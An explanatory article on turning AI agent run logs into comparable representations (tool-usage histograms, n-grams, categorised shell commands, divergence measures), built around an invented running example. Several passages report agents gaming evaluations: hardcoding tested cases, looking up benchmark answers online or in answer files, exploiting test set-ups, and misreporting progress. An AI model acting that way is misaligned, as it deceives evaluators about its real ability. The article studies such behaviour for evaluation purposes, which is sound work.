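# Representing agent trajectories so that large populations of runs can be compared

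## What is being compared when thousands of agent runs are compared?

The AI agents now common in software work are language models that use tools. An agent reads a task, calls a tool such as a file search or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. Each run leaves a log. A company that tests a new model version, or monitors a deployed agent for a month, soon has thousands of these logs, some as long as a novel. Comparing them statistically instead of reading them requires a rule that turns each log into something a program can count or measure. That rule determines which differences between two sets of runs can be detected.

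### Agents, steps and trajectories

A model acts through a harness, the software that supplies its tools and prompts and runs the control loop, passing tool calls to the environment and results back to the model. The harness is also called a scaffold or framework, and usage is unsettled enough that Hugging Face published a guide, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) also includes the configured reasoning effort. With the same model (Claude Opus 4.8) in the same harness, the average run grew from 31.3 actions at the lowest effort setting to 54.4 at the highest.

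A step is one model output together with the tool calls it makes and the results they return. A trajectory is the ordered record of one whole run: messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results. The documentation of a common file format for such records, Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, contains a very short one. A user asks for the current price of Alphabet's stock. The model writes that it will search for the price and calls a tool named `financial_search` with two arguments, the ticker GOOGL and the metric "price". The tool returns a line of text with the price, 185.35 dollars. All of that is one step. In the next step the model makes no call and simply tells the user the price. (Harbor's own numbering also gives the user's question a step, so by its count the record has three.)

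Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the same idea as a formula. Let $C_1$ be the opening prompts, $G_k$ the model's output at step $k$ and $R_k$ the environment's response. The trajectory of a run with $K$ steps is then

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus G_1 \oplus R_1 \oplus G_2 \oplus R_2 \oplus \dots \oplus G_K \oplus R_K,$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". Tool results belong in the record because the model reads them before its next move. The formula fits harnesses that only ever append to the conversation. Where a harness shortens or summarises old messages, the full log and the text that the model actually had in front of it come apart.

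### Why the pass rate is not enough

Evaluators usually compare two agents by giving both the same tasks and measuring the share each one solves, called its pass rate. This works for ranking, but it combines very different kinds of failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. One of those agents refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and refusals lower a pass rate just as failures from lack of skill do. The institute adds that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

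Successful runs can differ just as much. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that fix the same bug, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it covers a single pair of runs and the agents differ in both model and harness.

Badertdinov and Golubev compared the workflows of agents with nearly equal solve rates. From a corpus of 143,209 trajectories, they took all 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness, used different models, and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 common tasks. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code, and the number of test runs. They counted a difference when the 95% confidence interval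 for the gap excluded zero. Every pair differed on at least two measures, and 58 pairs differed on at least three. With six measures, some gaps will appear by chance, so they also split each agent's repeated runs into halves and compared the halves with each other. The halves differed on two or more measures in 6.4% of splits and on three or more in 0.8%.

Chance therefore does not explain the result. But a gap may still be small even if its interval excludes zero, and two agents with equal solve rates may have solved different tasks. The same paper includes three cases that avoid both problems, all tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five of their runs. On one of them, Opus averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. These cases were picked for their contrast, and a typical gap may well be smaller.

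Behavior also changes between successive versions of one model line, sometimes in ways that another simple summary, the average number of actions per run, would miss. That average was nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 (47.2 and 47.6), but the share of file reads that used a command for fetching selected lines rose from 6.9% to 57.7%.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, say that a metric *does not identify* a property of behaviour if two agents can tie on the metric and still differ in the property. In one of their examples, two agents are debugging code. Agent A hardcodes the cases that the tests check, and agent B repairs the underlying fault. Both pass every test, so passing does not identify whether the repair is sound.

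### Populations and representations

An agent given the same task twice will produce two different trajectories. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times on each of 500 coding tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Variation remained even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always choose the most likely next word. Each trajectory is therefore one sample from the distribution of runs an agent could produce, and claims about how the agent behaves are claims about that distribution.

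Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write the distribution out for a trajectory $\tau$ made up of a task, actions and observations. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that agent $i$ produces a $\tau$ with $K$ actions is

$$P_i(\tau) = w \cdot e_0 \cdot \pi_i(a_1 \mid h_1) \cdot e_1 \cdot \pi_i(a_2 \mid h_2) \cdot e_2 \cdots \pi_i(a_K \mid h_K) \cdot e_K .$$

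Here $w$ is the probability of receiving this task, and $e_0$ is the probability of the first observation. The factor $\pi_i(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_k$ after the history $h_k$, and $e_k$ is the probability that the environment then responds as it did. $P_i$ determines the agent's success rate, how often it uses each tool, and any other regularity in its recorded behaviour. But only the factors $\pi_i$ describe the agent itself. A new mix of tasks changes $w$, and therefore $P_i$, even if the model and harness stay the same.

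A population is a set of runs that share a condition, such as one model version or one deployment month. For statistical purposes, two populations are samples from distributions $P$ and $Q$. We compare them to find out whether $P$ and $Q$ differ, and how.

Nobody compares $P$ and $Q$ directly, because raw trajectories are long texts and hardly any two are the same. The analyst applies a representation: a function $f$ that turns each trajectory into something comparable, such as a number, a vector, a graph or a set of labels. "Passed or failed" is a representation, and a drastic one, since it sends every trajectory to 1 or 0. Once $f$ has done its work, the analyst has samples from a new distribution $P_f$, in which each value $z$ collects the probability of all the trajectories that $f$ maps to it:

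$$P_f(z) = \sum_{\tau:\, f(\tau)=z} P(\tau).$$

**If $P_f$ and $Q_f$ are identical, no test that receives only the output of $f$ can tell $P$ from $Q$.** A test takes two lists of values and returns "different" or "no difference found". Since the values have the same distribution whether the second population comes from $P$ or $Q$, the test returns "different" equally often in both cases, and its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. For example, if two agents each solve 70% of randomly drawn tasks, no statistic can distinguish them from pass/fail records alone, however many runs are collected.

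There is also a version for partial loss, the data-processing inequality. Measure the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\tau |P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcome. The inequality is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_f, Q_f) \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q).$$

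*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The version in *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) also covers randomised procedures, which matters here because one family of representations uses a language model to label runs, and the model may label the same run differently each time.

The converse of this rule does not hold, because a hundred runs may be too few to reveal a difference between $P_f$ and $Q_f$ even when one exists. Determining how many runs are enough is a question for statistical tests. The representation that keeps the most information is also not necessarily the best. The function that returns each trajectory unchanged loses nothing, but it is nearly useless for comparison because even two samples from the same agent would have almost no records in common.

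A representation is meant to discard some information. Harnesses expose different tools and record them under different names, and Badertdinov and Golubev point out that comparing raw commands confuses what an agent did with how its harness recorded it. Anyone who chooses a representation assumes that certain differences don't matter. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, an analyst can still apply a different function to the original logs, provided someone kept them, because the rule restricts only what can be done with the output of $f$.

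Five families of representation do most of the work in practice:

- A *tool-usage histogram* gives the share of calls that goes to each tool or category of call.
- *Action n-grams* are counts of short runs of consecutive calls, for example an edit followed at once by a test.
- *Process-mining graphs* come from the study of business workflows, and their arrows count how often one kind of call directly follows another.
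- An *embedding* is a vector that a neural network computes from text so that similar meanings lie close together; *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses embedded trajectories to pick a small set of test tasks that covers the range of an agent's behaviour.
- *Behaviour labels* are categories such as "tests after editing" that a language model assigns to a step or a run.

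Histograms, n-grams and graphs all presuppose that somebody has already sorted the raw tool calls into countable events.

### Steps, runs and pooled populations

An analyst can apply any of these at the level of the step, the run, or the pooled population. At the step level, each step receives its own value, such as "test" or "search". At the run level, each trajectory receives one value, such as its number of tests or its complete sequence of calls. At the population level, the analyst pools the calls from all the runs and gives them a single summary, such as "12% of calls were tests".

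Moving up a level applies another function, so the information-loss rule applies again. Pooling erases which calls belonged to the same run and gives long runs more weight. If one run has 90 calls, 45 of them tests, and another has 10 calls and no tests, then 45% of the pooled calls are tests, while the average of the two runs' own shares is 25%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the typical call and the second the typical run.

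Some properties exist only at the level of the run. Badertdinov and Golubev record "unverified termination", which means that the agent changed files in the repository and no passing test followed. Total counts of edits and tests across a population can't show this, because it depends on the order of events within each run. Shu and colleagues similarly object that aggregate counts hide sparse, local events, such as a skipped check or an early look at the wrong file.

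### A running example

A small invented data set makes it possible to work through each representation by hand. The agent repairs code and has five tools: S (search), R (read), E (edit), T (test) and X (submit). Each population has 100 runs.

| Population | Runs | Sequence of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | S R E R T R X |
| Order change | 100 | S R T R E R X |
| Mixture change | 50 | S R E R X |
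| | 50 | S R E R T R T R X |
| Argument change | 100 | S R E R T R X, but in 10 runs one R opens a file that holds the expected answer |

Real populations are never this uniform. All four could have the same pass rate, and a developer would still want to know about each change.

With the order change, the agent runs its test before the edit and none after it. The early test may have helped by reproducing the bug, but the submitted code is never tested, so the developer loses the evidence within each run that the final edit works. The effect on how many tasks get solved is less clear. Across the agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), those that spent more effort on validation tended to solve a larger share of tasks (a correlation of +0.50), but one agent solved 78% with almost no validation. Agents that test more also differ in other respects, so the correlation cannot show that testing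 helps.

The mixture change replaces one shared habit with two, so that half of the runs submit without testing and the other half test twice. An instruction that the model follows only some of the time could produce this split. Each user gets a single run, not the average of a hundred, so the fifty untested submissions matter most to the developer.

The argument change alters the purpose of one call but leaves the sequence of tools the same. In ten runs the agent looked up the answer, so a pass in those runs is no evidence that it can repair code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents (2026)* calls this an unearned pass, meaning full credit for a solution that does not reflect the ability the task was meant to test.

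Real agents sometimes solve benchmark tasks by finding the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed transcripts from the 40 security challenges of the Cybench benchmark and found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution from the internet, and one for the older model o3. The audit in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that 331 of the 494 runs it examined on a benchmark called Frontier Science had exploited a weakness in the test's set-up, mostly by gaining access to a source of the answers. The audit's figures cover only the runs it examined, and several of its groups consisted of runs already under suspicion, so these figures don't show how common the behaviour is across benchmarks.

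## How does a raw tool call become an event that can be counted?

The agent in the running example has a separate tool for each kind of action. Many real coding agents do much of their work through a single tool, often named "bash", that runs whatever shell command the model writes. If the example's agent worked only through bash, its baseline run S R E R T R X would appear in the log as seven calls to the same tool. All four populations would have the same histogram of tool names, with one bar at 100%. Counting pairs or triples of calls wouldn't help, because bash would always follow bash. Only the mixture change would still be detectable, because its runs have five or nine calls instead of seven.

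A search now differs from a test in the command text inside the call, so the analyst assigns each call to a category before counting anything. A categorized call is an event, and the full set of categories is the alphabet of the analysis. Every histogram, n-gram or process graph depends on that alphabet, because no later count can separate two kinds of call that share a category.

### Shell commands in two million real calls

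*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 18,000 coding sessions collected from developers who had agreed to log their work in public repositories. The sessions come mainly from eight widely used coding agents and contain 1,996,558 tool calls, which the researchers sorted as follows.

| Category | Share of calls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted shell commands | 15.7% | `sed`, `sleep`, `docker`, `for` |
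| Read | 14.7% | the harnesses' own file-reading tools |
| Edit | 14.0% | the harnesses' own editing tools |
| Shell: files | 12.3% | `cd`, `ls`, `cat`, `find`, `rm` |
| Git | 10.5% | `git`, `gh` |
| Text search | 7.7% | a search tool, and `grep` or `rg` in the shell |
| Shell: build | 5.9% | `go`, `python`, `cargo`, `npm`, `make` |
| Subagents and task lists | 5.7% | `Task`, `Agent`, `TaskUpdate` |
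| Shell: network | 1.6% | `ssh`, `curl` |
| Everything else | 11.9% | writing new files, web search, questions to the user |

The five shell categories, including Git, make up about 46% of all calls. The true shell share is higher because the text-search row also contains some shell commands. Without parsing, nearly half of the agents' calls would fall into a single category. Even after parsing, the largest category is the unsorted remainder.

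This alphabet spreads one kind of act over several rows. An agent can read a file with a dedicated tool (Read), with `cat` (Shell: files), or with `sed`, which can print selected lines (unsorted). It also puts different acts in one row, such as displaying a file with `cat` and deleting one with `rm`. Commands in the build row can compile a program, run it, or run its tests, and there is no separate category for testing. The table works well for Baumann and colleagues' purpose, which was to describe what agents use their calls for. But these categories can't reveal the order change or the mixture change in the running example, because both concern tests.

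A single shell call can also contain several commands. For example, `cd app && pytest && git commit` changes directory, runs the tests and saves the code changes to the project's history. An analyst can classify such a call by its first command or its most informative one, or split it into three events. The unsorted row includes `for`, `set` and `source`, which often open a longer script. This suggests that *SWE-chat* sorted calls by their first word. Under that rule, the example would count as a file operation and the test run would not be counted.

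### Rules written by hand

The most direct way to build an alphabet is to write a rule for each kind of call. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, did this for 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The runs came from 126 pairings of a model with a harness, and the 43 harnesses had no common log format. The researchers therefore wrote 45 parsers to extract each turn's reasoning, action and response. They then matched the actions against 184 patterns, 97 for named tool calls and 87 for shell commands, and assigned each to one of six categories:

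- *Exploration* covers `cat`, `grep`, `find` and the harnesses' own file viewers and code search.
- *Modification* covers editor commands, patches and `sed`.
- *Test* covers test runners such as `pytest`.
- *Navigation* covers `cd` and `pwd`.
- *Utility* covers `git`, `pip`, plan selection and submission.
- *Unknown* covers whatever no rule matched.

A `grep` in the shell and a call to a harness's search function both count as exploration, so the categories can be compared across harnesses that share no tool names.

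To check the rules, Ma and colleagues compared them with 500 turns that they had labelled by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the two labellings agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each category appears in each labelling. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The classifier scored above 0.85, which is good agreement, but the 500 turns came from only five of the 43 harnesses. Most parsers handle a particular log format, so accuracy on five harnesses is weak evidence about the rest. The researchers audited the parsers' output more widely, on a random 1% sample from all 126 configurations.

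Kappa also doesn't measure whether the categories suit the question. This scheme lists `sed` under modification, but `sed` edits a file when called with one option and only prints some of its lines when called with another. A rule based on the command's name counts both as edits. If a new model version started reading files through `sed`, its share of modifications would rise even if it made no more edits than before. Git has a similar problem, because an agent can use it to inspect its own changes, save them, or look through a project's history.

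The share of unmatched calls should also be checked. In 122 of the 132 configurations the researchers checked, at most 5% of actions were unknown, and the median was 0.4%. They excluded one configuration, with 65% unknown, from all analyses of action shares. Unknown rates were higher among agents that act through structured tool calls instead of shell commands, so excluding badly parsed agents disproportionately removes those that use structured calls.

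### A vocabulary learned from the traces

An alphabet can also come partly from the data. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) presents ProcGrep, a software library that applies byte-pair encoding to agent actions. This compression method, which language models use to break text into frequent fragments, repeatedly replaces the most common pair of adjacent symbols with one new symbol.

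Take two short traces, R R E T E T X and S R E T X. Their adjacent pairs have these counts:

| Pair | R R | R E | E T | T E | T X | S R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

E T is the most frequent, so it becomes a symbol of its own, written here as [ET]. The traces are now

$$\text{R R [ET] [ET] X} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{S R [ET] X},$$

nine symbols instead of twelve. The algorithm counts again. R [ET] and [ET] X now occur twice each, and the published procedure has no rule for ties, so an implementation has to supply one. Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size $K$ or no pairs remain.

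The new symbols stand for short routines. Here, [ET] means an edit followed immediately by a test. Only adjacent actions can merge, so [ET] would never form in the baseline of the running example, where the agent reads a file between its edit and its test. Oderinwale also tried an alternative, PrefixSpan, which finds patterns that allow other actions in between.

Merging loses no information about a trace, because anyone can expand [ET] back into E T, but merging can never split a symbol. ProcGrep starts from basic actions such as `read_file`, `edit` and `run_test`, so someone has already sorted the shell commands into actions, well or badly, before the learning begins. That sorting may have affected one of Oderinwale's results. Among runs in the same harness, 90% of those by Claude 3.5 had a test within five steps of an edit, compared with 0% for Claude 4, although Claude 4 solved 59.0%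 of its tasks and Claude 3.5 only 23.9%. Claude 4 may not have tested its edits, or it may have run its tests through ordinary shell commands that the sorting rules did not recognise. Oderinwale also reports that the newer Claude models spent an especially large share of their time in the shell. Only the original commands could show which happened.

Learned symbols can also grow very long. Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed series of stages, produced runs of 13 actions that the learned vocabulary compressed to one symbol each, or 0.077 of their original length. Suppose a new release of Agentless added one test to the series. The histogram of basic actions would shift slightly, but the histogram of learned symbols might change completely, because the symbol for the old series might no longer appear.

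Then there is the choice of $K$. Oderinwale tried a range of sizes and stopped at 192 symbols, where a score called the V-measure peaked at 0.644. The V-measure rates a grouping of items against a set of known labels:

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}.$$

Homogeneity, $h$, is high when each group contains items with only one label, and completeness, $c$, is high when all items with the same label fall into the same group. Both scores depend on what the labels are. The main text of the paper defines $h$ and $c$ in terms of actions and the procedures they belong to. In the captions of its plots, the labels are instead the agents' identities, and a grouping is correct when it puts all of one agent's trajectories together.

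If the captions are right, the score favours vocabularies that separate agents. Choosing a vocabulary by this score would then partly explain any later finding, on the same runs, that agents use the symbols differently. The effect is probably modest, because the merges depend only on frequency. The score was used only to set the vocabulary size, and it was roughly level between 128 and 256 symbols. But Oderinwale also preferred byte-pair encoding to PrefixSpan because it separated agents better. Anyone who uses ProcGrep to test whether two model versions differ should first choose the vocabulary using other runs.

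### Categories written by a language model

Some agents leave no useful tool names. A tester who can only chat with a customer-service agent sees only its replies, and two replies that ask for the same booking number may share few words. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model read all the collected conversations and write a shared list of activities, such as `request_confirmation`. The model then labels each turn with one activity from the list and with the user action that preceded it. Differently worded replies with the same purpose get the same activity label.

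Their lists of activities are long relative to the number of conversation turns they came from. For airline, retail and telecom agents, the researchers collected at most 72 turns each and obtained between 30.0 and 42.8 activities on average. For a banking agent, at most 160 turns yielded an average of 95.8 activities. That is fewer than two and a half turns per activity, and often fewer than two. An activity seen once is useful for finding places in a workflow worth testing, which was Lin and colleagues' goal, but it is nearly useless for comparing how often two agents do something.

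They report no accuracy figure for the labels. Even accurate labels would pose a difficulty for comparison, because the model writes its list from the conversations in front of it. Run separately on two months of logs, it could call the same activity `request_confirmation` in one and `ask_before_booking` in the other, and the two months would seem to have little in common. One list has to serve both populations, with a category for turns that fit nothing on it, so that new behaviour remains visible. (A language model can also describe actions without sorting them: the software library *Hodoscope* uses one to summarise each action and then embeds the summaries.)

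### How fine should the alphabet be?

Consider three invented versions of an agent, each with 100 calls.

| Call | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| `cat` in the shell | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Edit | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Test | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Version B reads as much as version A but sometimes uses a different command to do it. Version C reads less and edits more. If each of the four rows is its own category, the total variation distance from A is 0.2 for both B and C, so a change of tool name counts as much as a change of behaviour. If the analyst merges the two kinds of reading, the distance between A and B drops to 0 and the distance between A and C stays at 0.2. If the analyst also merges reading with editing as "file operations", both distances are 0. By the data-processing inequality, merging categories never increases a distance. The analyst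 hopes it removes the differences that don't matter before the ones that do.

Agent products often use different names for the same action. *SWE-chat*, for example, combines `Read` and `read_file` into one read category. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% between the data set's April and September 2026 releases, so a comparison of raw tool names across the two would have mixed other products' naming habits with any change in what agents did.

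Fine alphabets also make counts noisy. Suppose two samples of $n$ calls come from the same agent, the calls are independent, and all $m$ events are equally common. The measured distance between the samples will not be 0. On average it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{\pi n}}.$$

With 1,000 calls in each sample, the difference expected by chance is 0.04 for six event types and 0.25 for 192. A real shift of 0.1 would be easy to see with six types but hidden by chance variation with 192. Counting pairs of events makes the problem worse, since six types form 36 possible pairs and 192 form 36,864.

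But rare events are sometimes the interesting ones. Claude Code has a tool called `ExitPlanMode`, which the agent calls when it has finished a plan and is ready to start work. Baumann and colleagues found that it made up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted the agent. Users were evidently stopping agents whose plans they disliked. An alphabet that moved such a rare tool to "other" would have hidden this. Differences in command names can also be meaningful. The move towards reading selected lines that Badertdinov and Golubev found between two Claude Opus versions is a real change of habit, and a category called "read" hides it.

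An analyst can avoid some of this by storing each event at several levels, for example as shell, then test, then `pytest`, and comparing the populations at more than one level. If the populations differ only at the level of command names, the analyst needs to examine the commands themselves.

### Parallel calls, failed calls and gaps in the log

A model can request several calls in one step. If it requests a search (S) and a file read (R) together, then makes an edit (E) in the next step, the log might list S R E or R S E, depending on whether the harness records calls in the order they were requested or completed. If an update to the harness changes that order, the counts of adjacent events change even though the agent's behavior has not. The analyst can sort the calls within a step by a fixed rule, treat the pair as one combined event, or count both calls without treating either as the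 successor of the other. All three are defensible, but they give different n-grams and graphs, so analysts who publish a comparison have to state which one they used.

The analyst must also decide whether to count failed calls. If an edit fails because the text to be replaced is not in the file, and a second attempt succeeds, the log contains E E but the file changed once. Keeping both calls records what the agent attempted, while dropping the failed one records only what happened to the code. Giving failed calls their own symbols preserves both kinds of information but can double the number of event types. Ma and colleagues search the tool responses for 15 types of error message. For some analyses, they label each turn with its category, whether the previous turn produced an error, and which third of the run it falls in, which turns six categories into up to $6 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ event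 types.

Their error types include test failures. In the order-change population of the running example, the agent may run its early test to confirm the bug by seeing the test fail, and this scheme would record that as an error. A call that could not run is a different event from a call that ran and reported a failure, but error messages alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

Missing records are the hardest to notice, because a count of zero can mean that the agent never did something or that nobody logged it. *SWE-chat* has records of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent gives part of a task, only where the product supports such logging. The agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions. If one population's logs include the subagents' calls and the other's do not, the second will seem to search and read less. Ma and colleagues dropped logs that they could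 not divide into turns and submissions that recorded only the final code change. In the logs they kept, a turn was one model call in most harnesses but a whole stage of work in Agentless and similar designs, so they did not compare turn counts between the two.

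## What do tool-usage histograms and action n-grams preserve?

Once every call has a category, the simplest count is the tool-usage histogram, which gives the share of calls in each category and discards their order, arguments and results. There are two ways to build one for a whole population, and they can give different shares for the same runs.

### Averaged and pooled histograms

Suppose run $i$ has $L_i$ calls, and $n_i(a)$ of them are events of type $a$. The histogram of that run is

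$$h_i(a) = \frac{n_i(a)}{L_i}.$$

In the running example, the baseline run is S R E R T R X. Three of its seven calls are reads, so R gets 3/7, and S, E, T and X get 1/7 each.

For $N$ runs, the analyst can average the run histograms, or add up all the calls first and then divide:

$$\bar h(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i(a), \qquad H(a) = \frac{\sum_i n_i(a)}{\sum_i L_i}.$$

The average $\bar h$ describes the typical run, and the pooled histogram $H$ describes the typical call. *IdeaTrail* (2026), which presents agent runs on scientific ideation, pools the calls and finds that 51.2% of them were reads. *COGENT* (2026), which compares the mouse and keyboard actions of agents with those of people, also pools them. *SkillGym* (2026) instead averages the proportions from each run. Pooling gives long runs more weight, and the effect can be considerable. For one model in *SkillGym*, runs with more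 than 60 messages made up 15% of the runs but 31% of the text.

The two histograms differ by exactly

$$H(a) - \bar h(a) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, h(a))}{\bar L},$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean run length and the covariance is taken across runs. If long runs devote a larger share of their calls to testing than short runs do, pooling raises the share of tests. If length and share are unrelated, the two methods agree.

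They don't agree in the mixture change, where fifty runs have five calls and no test, and the other fifty have nine calls and two tests.

| Population | S | R | E | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, by either method | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Mixture change, pooled | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Mixture change, averaged | 0.156 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0.156 |

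Each population contains 700 calls, 100 of which are tests, so the pooled histograms are identical. But the average share of tests falls to $\tfrac12(0 + \tfrac29) = 0.111$.

The averaged histogram does change, but it would look the same if every run had tested slightly less. It also changes only because the runs with two tests are longer. If those runs had needed seven calls instead of nine, their share of tests would be 2/7, and the average would return to 1/7. The reliable difference is in the individual runs, since every baseline run contains a test and half of the mixture runs contain none. An analyst needs one histogram per run to count the runs without tests, because the average and the pooled total don't preserve that information.

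The software company nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, using 730 runs of each model in the same harness. Sonnet took about three verification steps for every edit, and GPT-5 took about one for every three edits. About 40% of the GPT-5 runs contained no verification at all. The ratio alone doesn't show this, because an agent that checked its work a little in every run could have the same ratio.

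The true figure may be lower because of how the actions are labeled. nilenso's rules label every run of a script named "reproduce" as reproducing the bug, even when the agent runs it after the edit to check whether the bug is gone. The harness's prompt instructs agents to rerun the script after the edit, and GPT-5 ran such scripts 1,067 times, compared with 375 for Sonnet.

### Measuring the distance between two histograms

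Many studies reduce a comparison of two histograms $p$ and $q$ to one number, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$ be the histogram halfway between them. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac12 \sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly $m$ approximates one of the original histograms. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical histograms and at most 1, as *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It reaches 1 when the histograms have no events in common.

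Take two of the invented agent versions from the previous section. Version A spends 50% of its calls on reading, 30% on editing and 20% on testing. Version C spends 30%, 50% and 20%. Halfway between them is 40%, 40% and 20%. Testing contributes nothing, because its share is the same in both, and the two halves of the formula are equal, so

$$\mathrm{JSD} = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.161 - 0.125 = 0.036.$$

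In this example, a fifth of all calls have moved from reading to editing, and the total variation distance is 0.2, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.036. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so moving a tenth of the calls would give about 0.009. Some papers, including *COGENT*, instead report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.19 here. Numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version of the measure, logarithm base and alphabet.

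The divergence also depends on which distributions are compared. Between the baseline and the mixture change, it is 0 for the pooled histograms and 0.002 for the averaged ones. For the number of tests per run, the baseline always has one and the mixture has either none or two, so the distributions don't overlap and the divergence is 1.

The divergence between two samples from one agent, like the total variation distance, is not 0. *AgentMark* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same agent using the probabilities elicited from it for its possible behaviours. The divergence was about 0.07 at the first step. Over whole runs it averaged 0.18 on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, and 0.46 on ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the runs' histories differed more. Because runs of the same agent diverge, the divergence between two versions should be compared with the divergence between two samples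 of one version. The *AgentMark* values can't serve as thresholds for pooled histograms, since they come from distributions at single steps.

### Changes that shares hide

The shares in a histogram add up to one, so the share of one activity can fall because another has grown. In Badertdinov and Golubev's runs of Claude Opus 4.8, the number of edits per run rose from 5.4 at the lowest level of reasoning effort to 8.3 at the highest, while the share of edits fell from 19.9% to 15.4%. Exploration and reading grew faster, from 14.4 to 27.1 actions per run. Someone who saw only the histogram might think the agent had become more reluctant to edit. Reporting counts per run next to the shares prevents this mistake. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of 408 runs, likewise separates changes in overall effort from changes in higher-level behaviour.

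A new habit can also become widespread while barely changing a histogram. Opus 4.8 used Git to inspect its own changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest effort level and 66.8% at the highest. Over the same range, the share of all actions that inspected changes rose only from 0.7% to 2.2%. One added call is enough for a run to show the habit, but it is a small fraction of a run with more than 50 actions.

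Common tools make this worse because they take up most of the histogram. *TraceLab* (2026) describes the tool calls of Claude and Codex in coding work. The three most common tools account for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's, and command execution is the most common for both. A histogram can also show the time spent on each tool instead of the number of calls, and the two can look very different. Calls lasting over a minute made up only 4.9% of Claude's calls but 92% of its total tool time. An operator worried about delays would want the histogram of time, but the count of calls is usually a better starting point for studying what the agent chose to do.

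### N-grams and the order of events

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive events. A run of $L$ calls contains $L-n+1$ n-grams, so the seven-call baseline has six bigrams and five trigrams. The analyst counts n-grams within each run, because joining the logs end to end would create false pairs, such as X S, from the end of one run and the start of the next.

N-grams restore some of the order that the histogram throws away. But in the running example, bigrams don't restore enough.

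| | Baseline: S R E R T R X | Order change: S R T R E R X |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | S R, R E, E R, R T, T R, R X | S R, R T, T R, R E, E R, R X |
| Trigrams | S R E, R E R, E R T, R T R, T R X | S R T, R T R, T R E, R E R, E R X |

These two populations have the same histograms and the same bigram counts. A bigram records only an event's immediate neighbours. In both populations, the edit and the test each have a read on either side, so swapping them doesn't change any bigram count.

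Trigrams can capture what comes immediately before and after a read. The baseline has S R E, E R T and T R X, while the order change has S R T, T R E and E R X instead. Each population has five equally common trigrams, two of which occur in both, so the divergence is 0.6.

Pooled bigram counts don't reveal the mixture change either. The fifty runs without a test each lose one R T and one T R, and the fifty runs with two tests each gain one of both, so the totals stay the same. Pooled trigrams do differ, with a divergence of 0.12. The new trigrams are E R X, from runs that submit without a test, and T R T, from runs that test twice.

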